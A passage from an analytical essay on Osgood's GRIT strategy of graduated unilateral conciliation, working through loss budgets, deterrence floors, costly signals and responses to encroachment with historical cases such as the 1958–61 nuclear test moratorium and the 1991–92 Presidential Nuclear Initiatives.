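The estimate depends on the assumed response rates. If a fearful counterpart has a slow bureaucracy and answers only 20 per cent of steps, five silences raise the estimate from 0.30 to just 0.44. Five steps in one month may also count as only one observation, because the counterpart has not had time to decide anything. A fearful counterpart that waits for a record of kept promises will also answer later steps more readily than early ones, so its first silences are weaker evidence than the table implies.

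The initiator can also misread the response. Crescenzi and colleagues cite Axelrod and Robert Keohane's argument that détente between the superpowers collapsed partly because each side thought the other was exploiting its restraint. In computer tournaments with occasional mistakes, versions of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgive a defection do better, but the best amount of forgiveness depends on the opponents. A strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won Axelrod's first tournament but came 24th in his second, which had different competitors.

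An expansionist counterpart that understands the rule can defeat it by imitating a fearful one. If it reciprocates 40 per cent of the time, both types behave alike and the estimate stays at 0.30. With the payoffs above, however, imitation lowers the expansionist's average from 5 points a round to 4.2, while the initiator averages 1.2, slightly more than in deadlock. Imitation is a serious danger mainly when the replies are empty gestures, or when the counterpart is waiting for a step big enough to be worth exploiting, which is why limits on step size matter.

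An exploiter gives up less if it imitates a reciprocator only part of the time. Suppose the counterpart exploits three steps, reciprocates the fourth, and repeats the pattern. Each reciprocation divides the odds that it is an exploiter by four, which more than cancels the effect of three silences. The estimated probability peaks at 0.59, drops to 0.27 after the fourth step, and never reaches 0.75. Meanwhile, the initiator falls a point further behind deadlock every four steps. The estimate does not show this loss, but a running total of gains and losses would, so the initiator also needs a loss budget, which is a fixed limit on what it will give up without reciprocation.

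### How three great powers responded

The response rates in the example are invented, but Goldstein and Freeman (1990) studied real governments in *Three-Way Street*, which covers relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used events data, in which coders score publicly reported acts as more or less cooperative or hostile, to estimate how far each government's behaviour followed its own past conduct and how far the others'. They also traced six initiatives, including Zhou Enlai's at the Bandung conference in 1955, Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing in 1985.

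All three governments tended to meet cooperation with cooperation, and none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. But they also tended to continue their earlier behaviour. Relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) described the three powers' behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. This supports Osgood's case for patience, because a government acting from routine may ignore a step without intending to exploit it.

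Goldstein and Freeman also simulated several strategies, including two versions of GRIT. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, reports that the most effective strategy was a progressive GRIT, in which the initiator's level of cooperation rises steadily. An extended GRIT also produced a trend towards cooperation, but it lasted only as long as the unilateral steps continued.

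The result for extended GRIT fits poorly with Osgood's expectation that persistence would change the counterpart's picture of the initiator and that cooperation would then sustain itself. In the simulation, the initiator had to keep taking initiatives to maintain cooperation. The progressive version did better, but an initiator that keeps raising its offer regardless of the response abandons the one condition in Rule 3. The simulations are also based on how three governments behaved in the past, so they do not show what happens when a counterpart studies the policy and sets out to exploit it.

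Rajmaira and Ward, however, found no short-term reciprocity among the same three powers, according to Crescenzi and colleagues. Each power mostly followed its own past behaviour, and relations gradually returned to a normal level after a disturbance. If they are right, a short series of steps would achieve little, and a long one would take effect slowly.

Schneider and colleagues ran their own test on American and Soviet behaviour from 1948 to 1989. They attributed the improvement in relations largely to Gorbachev's rise to power, and found that hostile events overwhelmed the effect of his unilateral initiatives. Their test is only indirect evidence about persistence, however, because they examined what made Soviet policy towards the United States more cooperative, whereas GRIT is meant to change the other side's behaviour.

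Reciprocity may also occur without leading to lasting cooperation. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, studied twelve pairs of governments and other parties. They found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, but it did not predict whether long-term cooperation would grow. An initiator whose step is reciprocated therefore cannot assume that the conflict is ending.

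The other side need not reciprocate fully for an initiative to encourage cooperation. In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, Goldstein (1995) built a formal model from earlier findings, in which partial reciprocity was surprisingly effective at creating the conditions for cooperation. An initiator that counts only equal concessions as responses may therefore stop too early.

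### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The longest trial of restraint in Osgood's time began before his book appeared. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a suspension of nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. Talks opened in Geneva that October. The United States and Britain stopped testing at the end of the month, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would refrain too. American testers in Nevada had rushed through as much of their programme as they could in the last weeks before the deadline.

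The American suspension was to last a year. Time reported that Eisenhower then extended it by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which objected mostly because the suspension held up research on compact weapons with less fallout. The talks made little progress. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in February 1960 the Soviet Union refused a phased treaty that would have begun with atmospheric tests. A month later the Western powers refused a Soviet call for a voluntary moratorium on all major tests because it lacked adequate controls. Neither superpower resumed testing, even after the U-2 affair wrecked the Paris summit in May.

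On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in the next three months and puts the largest at 58 megatons, though the estimate in other American records is 50. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September. Kennedy looked for a diplomatic agreement before allowing tests in the atmosphere, which restarted on 25 April 1962.

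The moratorium followed some of Osgood's rules. Eisenhower announced his offer well in advance, and the United States stopped testing on schedule and held to the moratorium for nearly three years through serious incidents. But American restraint depended on Soviet restraint from the start, so it was not an unconditional step. Washington also specified the reciprocation it wanted, which Rule 7 advises against. And the moratorium was one measure in one sphere, not a varied series that could grow as the other side responded.

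Critics of unilateral restraint can read the episode as exploitation. The Soviet Union could hardly have conducted 31 tests in three months without preparing them beforehand, and it must have done at least some of that work during the moratorium. It chose when to resume, and its atmospheric programme had a head start of nearly eight months over the American one. Kennedy's search for an agreement, however reasonable, added to that lead.

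Other sources describe the moratorium as fragile and say it collapsed under several pressures. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) blames the stalled Geneva talks, where the two sides could not agree on inspecting underground explosions. The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) points to nuclear weapons establishments that had wanted to resume testing from the beginning, and to tension that peaked with the Berlin Wall. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the moratorium. The National Security Archive (2003), which published their collection, attributes the moratorium's collapse to pressures to test on both sides.

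The two readings are compatible. Stalled talks and the crisis over Berlin may explain why the Soviet government wanted to resume testing, while its preparations explain why it gained from moving first. The gain was limited because the United States could resume testing underground within about two weeks. But a rule to stop when steps went unanswered would have given Washington no warning, since the Soviet Union also refrained from testing until the end of August 1961.

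## Keeping steps small and retaliatory capacity intact

The end of the test moratorium did the United States relatively little harm because it had kept its arsenal and its ability to test. Osgood wanted every initiator to be in that position. Rules 1 and 2 specify which forces the initiator must keep, and Rule 3 limits how much the initiator risks in any one step.

### What the initiator keeps

Rules 1 and 2 leave the initiator free to concede whatever it does not need to deter a nuclear attack or answer a conventional one. Both therefore assume a deterrence floor, the level of retaliatory capacity below which the opponent is no longer deterred. The nuclear floor is close to a fixed number. If 200 warheads would do unacceptable damage, they would do so whether the opponent owned 1,000 warheads or 5,000, provided the opponent could not destroy or intercept them. The conventional floor rises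 with the opponent's strength, because an army that can hold a border against an equal force may lose to one twice its size. A conventional concession that also strengthens the opponent therefore both reduces the initiator's capacity and raises the floor it must stay above.

The apparent size of a concession is a poor guide to how close it brings the initiator to the minimum retaliatory capacity it must keep. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, an entire class of arms. As Bidgood and Revill recount, his science advisers had found these weapons slow to act, unpredictable and of little use on the battlefield, and a National Security Council meeting judged their retaliatory value "not great". The United States kept its chemical weapons, partly as a deterrent, and its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union later signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons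 but took advantage of the American renunciation by secretly expanding its own programme. Even so, the United States could still deter an attack.

### Small steps and a large total

Because Rule 3 allows larger steps only after reciprocation, an initiator that gets no response never loses much at once, but its losses can add up. Suppose it starts with 100 units of capacity and has a deterrence floor of 60. Twenty unanswered steps of 2 units bring it to the floor, and the twenty-first takes it below. Rule 3 does not distinguish that step from the first, since both are the same size. Halving the steps to 1 unit doubles the number the initiator can take before reaching the floor, but the counterpart still gains the same 40 units.

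If an initiator gives up 2 per cent of its remaining capacity at each step instead of a fixed amount, its steps get smaller, but not fast enough to protect it. Starting from 100 units, it has 100 × 0.98^*k* units after *k* steps, which is 60.3 after the twenty-fifth step and 59.1 after the twenty-sixth.

The initiator can safely give up even less if the counterpart gains what the initiator loses, as might happen with territory or technology. Assume that the counterpart also began with 100 units, and that the initiator needs at least 60 per cent of the counterpart's strength to deter it. After twelve steps of two units each, the initiator has 76 units and the counterpart has 124, so the initiator needs 74.4. A thirteenth step would leave the initiator with 74 units when it needs 75.6.

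| Each step gives up | Deterrence floor | Unanswered steps the initiator can afford | Capacity after the last of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 60 units | 20 | 60 |
| 2% of what remains | 60 units | 25 | 60.3 |
| 2 units, which the counterpart gains | 60% of the counterpart's strength | 12 | 76 |

### A loss budget and a moving floor

To limit the total, the initiator needs a loss budget. With a fixed floor, the largest safe budget is the difference between its capacity and the floor, here 40 units. If the counterpart gains whatever the initiator gives up, the calculation has to include both changes. Let *C* be the initiator's capacity, *D* the counterpart's, and *f* the fraction of the counterpart's strength that the initiator needs. After giving up a total of *T*, the initiator is safe as long as *C* − *T* is at least *f*(*D* + *T*), which means that

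*T* ≤ (*C* − *fD*)/(1 + *f*).

With the figures above, the budget is 40/1.6, or 25 units.

A budget fixed at the outset can become too large if the counterpart is also arming itself. After ten steps the initiator has 80 units and the counterpart 120, so the initiator can give up 5 more. But if the counterpart has meanwhile built another 10 units, the floor is 78 and the initiator can give up only 1.25, less than a single step. An initiator still using the original figure would take two more steps and end up 4.4 units below the floor. The initiator therefore has to recalculate the floor after every step.

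Recalculating also helps the initiator judge how much a reciprocation is worth. If the counterpart had dismantled 10 units instead of building them, the floor would have fallen to 66, and the initiator could safely have given up another 8.75 units. A cultural exchange might be welcome evidence of goodwill, but it would not lower the floor, so it would not justify enlarging the budget.

In practice the budget should be smaller than the maximum. The initiator can only estimate what deters its counterpart, and if the true floor could be as high as 70, an initiator that goes down to 60 may have passed it without noticing. Capacity above the floor is also valuable in itself. The stopping rule derived earlier ends the series after five unanswered steps when success promises five rounds of cooperation. At 2 units a step, the initiator would give up only 10 units.

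Instead of stopping, the initiator could make each unanswered step smaller, giving up 5 per cent of the remaining budget each time. With a budget of 40 units, the first step would take 2 units, the second 1.9 and the third about 1.8. The total approaches 40 but never reaches it, so the initiator could persist for as long as Rule 9 requires. However, this would depart from Rule 3, in which the steps carry about the same risk. The forty-sixth step would be only a tenth the size of the first, and the counterpart might not notice it.

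### Reversible and irreversible concessions

In the arithmetic so far, every surrendered unit is a permanent loss, but some concessions are easier to reverse than others. A government can resume suspended tests or put its bombers back on alert, but it would have to build a new warhead to replace a dismantled one and might have to fight to regain territory it had handed over.

The longer a reversible concession would take to recover, the more of it the initiator should count against its loss budget. If warheads in a depot take three weeks to return to their ships, they are no use in a crisis that peaks after one week. The initiator should count them as gone for that crisis, although it can still rely on them against a slower threat. Recovery also takes political will, and a government may hesitate to resume an activity it has publicly renounced, even after the other side has cheated.

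Reversible steps are less credible. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want reciprocation to choose measures that are costly and hard to reverse, because these show a genuine interest in arms control. They also warn that suddenly reversing a policy can itself be destabilising. An initiator worried about exploitation prefers low-cost, reversible steps, at least early on.

One compromise is to make the steps more permanent as they grow larger. The initiator could first move weapons into storage, then dismantle them once the counterpart had taken a comparable step. A step can do some good even if the initiator later reverses it. Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, declared in 2019, has since ended, but the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich argues in a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

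### The theory of small beginnings

Economists have studied how partners who do not trust each other can build cooperation gradually. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models two partners who enter a long-term relationship, neither knowing whether the other is a "good" type. They jointly decide how much is at stake at each point, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, where no alternative arrangement could make some types better off without making others worse off, the partners generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and the good types separate quickly from the bad.

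The most useful result for an initiator is that cooperation between good types remains possible no matter how pessimistic the partners are at the start. The earlier single-step calculation supports a similar conclusion. With ten rounds left, a full step was worth taking if the chance of reciprocation was above 5 per cent. If the initiator opens with a step a tenth that size and the counterpart responds just as readily, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. As long as the chance is above zero, some first step is small enough to be worth the risk.

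Rising stakes also give an impatient partner more reason to cooperate, as Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) explain in their account of this work in *Starting Small*. If the stakes grow, a partner that cheats now forfeits more later. In the earlier game, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat requires a counterpart to give each round at least two thirds of the weight of the one before. A counterpart that gives it only 0.6 falls short, but if the stakes grow by 20 per cent a round, the effective weight is 0.72 and it would cooperate. The stakes cannot grow for ever, though, and a counterpart that cooperates only because they are growing becomes dangerous when the growth stops.

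GRIT differs from Watson's partnership in ways that matter for exploitation. Watson's partners set the stakes jointly, while Osgood's initiator raises them alone and takes a risk before the counterpart does. The quick separation of types also depends on how firmly the partners can commit to a schedule, and Watson contrasts it with the result of an earlier paper, from 1999, in which they could renegotiate. Once a partner has proved to be a bad type, it is sensible to stop, but under Rule 9 the initiator is supposed to keep going.

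Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, modelled a more familiar example, in which companies look for suppliers in developing countries. A company can place a trial order to find out whether a supplier can carry out a large project, and look for another supplier if the trial goes badly. A government cannot replace a hostile neighbour and can only change its own policy, so what it learns from a failed trial is worth less to it.

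Andreoni and colleagues tested starting small in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma that each pair played twice. Each player could keep tokens at face value or give them to the partner at triple their value. The stakes over the two stages always totalled ten tokens. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson, a computer had divided the stakes at random, and pairs earned most when about a third of the tokens were at stake in the first stage. In the new sessions, each player proposed a division and the computer picked one of the two proposals. Players moved towards roughly the division that had earned most before, and they earned more from it than pairs had when the computer imposed it.

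A smaller first stage was not always better. As the first stage shrinks, even players who intend to defect later can cooperate in it at little risk, so their cooperation reveals little about what they will do next. A third of everything at stake is a far larger opening step than Osgood had in mind. The experiment suggests that a step can be too small to signal intent, but it does not give a figure for diplomacy, because it had two stages and no deterrence floor, and both players took the same risk at the same time.

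### Steps too cheap to convince

That is the main objection to Osgood's rule on size, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd supplied the theory behind it. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) treats conciliatory acts as costly signals. Players are either trustworthy, meaning they would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or untrustworthy, and they cannot tell which type they face. A signal reassures only if untrustworthy players would not send it too. The central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

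The payoffs used earlier can illustrate the idea. Imagine a government considering a conciliatory step that would cost it *c* points and has a probability *r* of persuading its rival to cooperate. If the government is sincere, success brings *n* rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 2*n* points more than deadlock. If it is insincere, it will exploit the rival's cooperation once, gain 4 points, and find itself back in deadlock. The step distinguishes sincere governments from insincere ones only if

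4*r* < *c* < 2*nr*.

With *r* at one half and ten rounds to come, a government has to give up between 2 and 10 points to show that it is sincere. Sincere and insincere governments would both gain by making a smaller sacrifice, so the rival learns nothing from it. If cooperation would last only two rounds, no sacrifice can show sincerity, because sincere governments then have no more to gain than insincere ones.

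An initiator who follows Osgood's advice to begin with little risk may therefore fall below the lower limit. The fearful counterpart, which the strategy is meant to win over, has good reason to ignore a gesture that a deceiver would also make, while an expansionist counterpart accepts the gesture anyway.

Osgood's defenders can reply that small steps add up. Suppose the rival waits until it has seen twenty-one steps, and the initiating government loses 0.1 points on each. An insincere government would have to lose 2.1 points for an expected gain of 2, so it would not begin. A sincere one would still find the series worthwhile. This reply works only if the rival does wait that long. If it might respond after three or four steps, a deceiver can risk trying, since it loses so little on each attempt.

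The initiator also has to be able to complete the whole series while keeping enough capacity to retaliate. In the discussion of announcements, the calculation about kept promises assumed that the counterpart initially saw a 10 per cent chance that the initiator was sincere. If an insincere initiator would carry out nine in ten of the small steps, a sincere one has to complete twenty-one before the counterpart thinks it is probably sincere. But with 2-unit steps and a floor of 60, it can take only twenty. If the counterpart gains what the initiator gives up, the initiator can take only twelve, which raise the estimate to just 28 per cent.

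Larger steps may be more convincing for the same total concession. If an insincere initiator would carry out only half of all 8-unit steps, four such steps raise the estimate to 64 per cent, for a total concession of 32 units. But if it would carry out about 66 per cent of them, a single 8-unit step is no more convincing than four small ones that add up to the same concession. The dispute between Osgood and his critics therefore depends partly on whether deceivers' reluctance to make a concession grows more than in proportion to its size. Either way, small steps have the advantage that the initiator can stop partway.

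A loss budget can therefore be too small as well as too large. If convincing the counterpart requires losing 35 units and the initiator can safely lose only 25, the initiator should not begin the series, because it would probably use up the budget without achieving anything.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long-running argument over whether suitable signals exist. Offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so they expect even harmless states to end up in conflict. Others believe that a harmless state can always find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This supports the logic of costly signals, but it does not guarantee that a government will have a suitable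 one to use with a particular rival.

Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing was a signal that seemed to require little sacrifice. On 28 July 1985 he wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August, at first until the end of the year and for longer if the United States also refrained. He announced it publicly the next day. Bidgood and Revill found that American officials saw a "grandstand call", partly because the public heard at almost the same time as they did. Bidgood and Revill also report some evidence that Moscow hoped limits on testing would hold back American work on space weapons. An ambitious government might gladly make a concession that hampers its rival in this way.

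Gorbachev extended the moratorium although the United States would not join it. The scholar Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill quote, thought this persistence began to break down Western distrust. Between July 1986 and July 1987, experts from the two countries met six times to discuss testing, and formal negotiations followed. The episode offers some support for the view that a signal can gain force through repetition. But if Goldstein and Freeman are right, in its first year and a half the moratorium won more support from the American public and U.S. allies than from the Reagan administration.

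### The nuclear initiatives of 1991–92

The largest exchange of unilateral nuclear concessions began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced cuts on live television. Some officers and politicians had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and Washington worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush invited Moscow to take parallel measures but made clear he would go ahead regardless. Koch reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Gorbachev was cautious but positive when Bush told him of the plan. Gorbachev announced his own measures eight days later. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin responded the next day for the newly independent Russia. Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that Yeltsin reaffirmed Gorbachev's pledges and expanded them somewhat.

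Bidgood and Revill list the measures in detail. The table gives the main ones from the autumn of 1991.

| | Pledged to eliminate or cancel | Pledged to store or stand down | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All ground-launched theatre weapons; two mobile missile programmes; new short-range missiles for aircraft | Tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines; bombers and some long-range missiles taken off alert | Most strategic forces; part of the naval tactical stockpile |
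| Soviet Union | Nuclear artillery munitions, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; a small mobile missile | Tactical naval weapons; bombers and 503 long-range missiles taken off alert | Most strategic forces; part of the naval and air defence stockpiles |

Bush's package complied with Rule 1, but he ignored Osgood's advice to start small and gave up whole categories of weapons at once. He could do so because the cuts left the United States well above the minimum it needed for deterrence. It kept its long-range missiles, submarines and bombers under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed with the Soviet Union in July. Its precision weapons had just proved effective in the Gulf War. They reduced its need for short-range nuclear weapons and helped it meet the conventional requirement in Rule 2.

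The concessions also gave up little that the United States wanted to keep. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Bush also wanted to save money because of a large budget deficit. Kydd's reasoning implies that such concessions should not have impressed a distrustful rival, and Bidgood and Revill report that many senior Soviet officials doubted the offer was genuine and needed some persuading.

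Moscow had its own reasons to reciprocate. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, identify control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus as a top concern. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Both governments were giving up weapons that had become a liability, and relations between them were already friendlier than at any time since Osgood devised GRIT. The exchange shows that large unilateral steps can succeed when both sides want the same thing, but it provides much less evidence about whether small steps can win over a hostile government or restrain a greedy one.

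Neither side agreed to inspections of the weapons it had promised to withdraw or destroy. Each had to rely mostly on its own intelligence and satellites, which can detect missile launchers much more easily than warheads in bunkers. Some of the pledges were also open-ended, and the United States could have reversed part of its own concession for nearly two decades. Sokov and Potter recount that American officials insisted on keeping many of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and that Washington did not decide to retire them until its 2010 nuclear policy review.

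American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out all its pledges on ground-based weapons. Russia rejected the complaints and maintained that the pledges were gestures of goodwill, not legal obligations. Outsiders could do little to settle the argument because there was no agreed count of the warheads that existed in 1991 and they had no right to inspect the depots. No treaty has since limited either country's theatre nuclear weapons.

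If Russia did keep weapons it had promised to destroy, the United States lost a reduction it had hoped for but could still retaliate against an attack on its own territory. In 1991, however, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his staff regarded tactical weapons stationed abroad as essential for reassuring allies and deterring attacks on them. Forces that deter an attack on the United States may not convince anyone that it would fight for distant allies, such as those in Europe. An initiator with several interests to defend needs a deterrence floor for each, and the floor it would reach first determines how much it can safely give up.

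## Answering encroachment firmly

An initiator that keeps all the forces it needs can still lose ground if it never uses them. GRIT therefore needs a rule for responding when the counterpart encroaches. Under the usual rule, the initiator resists the encroachment and restores the earlier position without escalating further, then resumes its initiatives.

Rule 2 gives the initiator the means to answer encroachment firmly, although doing so is not itself one of Osgood's ten rules. The psychologist Svenn Lindskold made retaliation an explicit part of the strategy when he tested it. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), a simulated GRIT player sometimes retaliated while carrying out its conciliatory steps.

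In the summary of their study, Bidgood and Revill list good practices for governments considering unilateral initiatives. One is to demonstrate publicly that an initiative has gone ahead, whether or not anyone reciprocates. None covers what to do if a rival takes advantage, so the list leaves out Osgood's rule of answering encroachment firmly.

### What the initiator has to decide

An initiator needs to define encroachment before it can respond to it. A counterpart that moves a border post has clearly taken something, but one that merely ignores an invitation to reciprocate has not, and under Rule 9 the initiator should carry on. The case is harder when a counterpart builds weapons that no agreement forbids while the initiator cuts its own. This shifts the balance against the initiator, but if the initiator resisted every such shift, it would be back in the arms race. It could publish a list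 of what it will resist, as in the arms limitation plans that Horowitz described. The list would prevent some misunderstandings, but an expansionist counterpart could also learn from it what it could take safely.

How sure the initiator must be that an encroachment was deliberate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that letting a deliberate encroachment pass loses the initiator 5 points, because it invites another, and that punishing an accident loses 20, because it ends ten rounds of cooperation each worth 2 points more than deadlock. The initiator should then punish only if the chance that the act was deliberate is above 20/(20 + 5), or 80 per cent. If it only restores the earlier position, and doing so after an accident loses 1 point in ill will, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. An initiator can therefore put a border post back on slight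 evidence, but needs much stronger evidence before it does anything harsher. This only works where restoring the position is a minor step. Retaking an island by force is a major escalation, even if the initiator wants no more than it had before.

The initiator also has to choose the size of its response. Deterrence depends on what the counterpart gains, although the initiator will naturally think of what it has lost itself. The two can differ widely. A radar station, for example, may be worth far more to the government that captures it than to the one that loses it.

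Finally, the initiator has to decide when to resume conciliation. After finishing the steps already announced, it can delay announcing new ones until the counterpart withdraws. If it resumes too early, the counterpart learns that a failed attempt at encroachment carries no penalty. But if the pause is long, a fearful counterpart may think the policy is over. The initiator can reduce that risk by saying what would end the pause, preferably something the counterpart can do quickly.

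### When an answer deters

Suppose that an encroachment gains the counterpart *g*. The initiator detects it with probability *p* and then answers in a way that costs the counterpart *d* in all, including the loss of whatever it took. On average, the encroachment pays whenever

*g* > *pd*.

If the initiator only takes back the gain, *d* equals *g*, and the counterpart can expect to keep (1 − *p*)*g*. Unless detection is certain, this is more than zero, so restoring the earlier position does not deter by itself. A thief who only had to return stolen goods when caught would likewise lose nothing by trying. If the initiator also imposes a penalty equal to the gain, *d* is 2*g*, which deters only if *p* is above one half.

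| Chance of detection | Total cost must exceed | Penalty beyond taking back the gain must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11*g* | 0.11*g* |
| 75% | 1.33*g* | 0.33*g* |
| 50% | 2*g* | *g* |
| 25% | 4*g* | 3*g* |
| 10% | 10*g* | 9*g* |

This is a problem for a rule that tells the initiator to go no further than restoring the earlier position. The rule can still deter an attempt if the counterpart loses *c* by making it, whether or not the initiator notices. Taking back the gain is then enough as long as *c* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*. With 90 per cent detection, an attempt is not worth making if that loss is a little over a tenth of the gain. Moving an army is more likely to meet this threshold than moving a fence.

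Besides detection, *p* also has to cover identifying the culprit and finding the political will to act. An initiator might notice 80 per cent of encroachments, identify the culprit in 75 per cent of those, and act in 80 per cent of the cases where it knows the culprit. The counterpart would then face a response only 48 per cent of the time, and a penalty equal to the gain would narrowly fail to deter it. If the initiator always acted when it knew the culprit, the figure would be 60 per cent and the same penalty would work.

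A slow answer deters less than a fast one. If the counterpart gives each round nine tenths of the weight of the one before, a loss that arrives five rounds late counts for only 59 per cent of its full value. A total loss of 2*g* then counts as about 1.18*g*, and it deters only if the chance of an answer is above 85 per cent.

The initiator can add to *d* without attacking anything by suspending cooperation. Suppose the two sides are cooperating, which is worth 2 points a round to the counterpart, and the counterpart seizes something worth 4 points. If the initiator takes it back and suspends cooperation for two rounds, the counterpart loses 8 points in total, which deters the seizure if the chance of an answer is above one half. A six-round suspension raises the loss to 16 points and lowers the threshold to one quarter. The initiator also loses 2 points a round during the suspension. But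 if the counterpart has only been collecting concessions without reciprocating, the initiator saves points by withholding them. This is a strong argument for pausing, even though Osgood's 1962 wording favours continuing through trouble elsewhere.

### Gains too small to answer

A response to encroachment deters only if the other side expects it. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the side that made it, as long as the other side believes it. For example, pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them. In his view, the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, for the West to fear the consequences, whether or not it thought the Soviet Union was the stronger side.

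The smaller the stakes, the harder such a threat is to believe. Few people would expect a government to risk war over one border post. Schelling described how a counterpart can exploit this with what he called salami tactics, a series of encroachments that are each too small to fight over. His example was a child told by its parents not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. Each step is not much worse than the one its parents just allowed.

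Slicing makes the inequality fail by reducing *p* to zero. If the initiator would lose 3 units by answering a slice worth 2, it is better off not answering, and a counterpart that knows this can take the slice whatever the size of *d*. Threatening a heavier punishment may make things worse, because carrying it out would usually do the initiator more harm, so the initiator would let larger slices pass.

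An initiator can respond to slicing in two ways. It can keep track of the slices and respond once their combined harm outweighs the harm of responding, though it then has to persuade onlookers that it is not overreacting to the last slice. Or it can develop responses as small as the slices, such as sending a patrol to remove the border post the same afternoon. The conventional forces in Rule 2 are useful here, but nuclear weapons are not, because nobody would believe a threat to use them over such a small encroachment.

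In a 2017 article, the political scientist Daniel Altman distinguished coercion, in which a state threatens its victim until the victim hands over territory, from the fait accompli, in which it takes the territory and expects the victim to accept the loss. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), he found 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, the latest being Russia's seizure of Crimea, but only 13 cessions made under public threats. Of these, 82 land grabs and 2 cessions occurred from 1945 onwards. The data exclude conquest by brute force, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990.

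Of the 112 land grabs, 28 were immediate attempts by the victim to retake territory, so victims responded this way in a third of the 84 distinct cases. A government that expected that rate of response would hold back only if the harm from a response was more than three times what it stood to gain. The rate probably understates how dangerous land grabs are in general, because governments choose targets they think the victim will give up, and the count omits every seizure that fear of a response prevented. Some governments misjudge the victim, as Argentina did in 1982 when it expected Britain to accept the loss of the Falkland Islands and Britain went to war.

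Altman has since extended his data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the resulting book, reports that miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945, and that image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers motivated many of the seizures. These motives make *g* hard to estimate. A leader who seized an island to look strong at home may keep some of that benefit after losing the island, so restoring the earlier position may not remove the whole gain. If an ambitious officer acted without orders, his government may never have weighed the consequences.

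### Accidents answered as attacks

An initiator that answers every apparent encroachment will sometimes punish an accident. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players using tit-for-tat take turns defecting after one mistaken defection and never return to mutual cooperation on their own. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate also defects by mistake, both players keep defecting.

Real disputes can deteriorate further because each side judges the size of the other's act for itself. If each side overestimates the other's acts by 20 per cent and matches its estimate, the tenth response will be about six times as large as the first act, although both governments believe they have only been matching each other. If each response were 80 per cent of the act that provoked it, the acts would shrink toward nothing, and all of them together would amount to five times the first. An initiator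 that wants to respond in proportion should therefore do somewhat less than it thinks the other side has done.

Keeping penalties small weakens deterrence. Suppose the initiator answers an encroachment by taking back the gain, *g*, and adding a penalty of *kg*. If the counterpart regards the penalty as an encroachment and answers by the same rule, its own penalty will be *k* times the initiator's, so the exchange dies out only if *k* is below 1. But the counterpart loses (1 + *k*)*g* when its original encroachment is answered, which deters it only if the initiator answers more than 1/(1 + *k*) of the time. When *k* is below 1, that fraction is always above one half. An initiator that misses half of all encroachments therefore cannot deter them and also be sure that the exchange will die out, unless the counterpart accepts the penalty as deserved. Announcing the penalty beforehand might make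 acceptance more likely, but it would require the sort of threat that Osgood distrusted.

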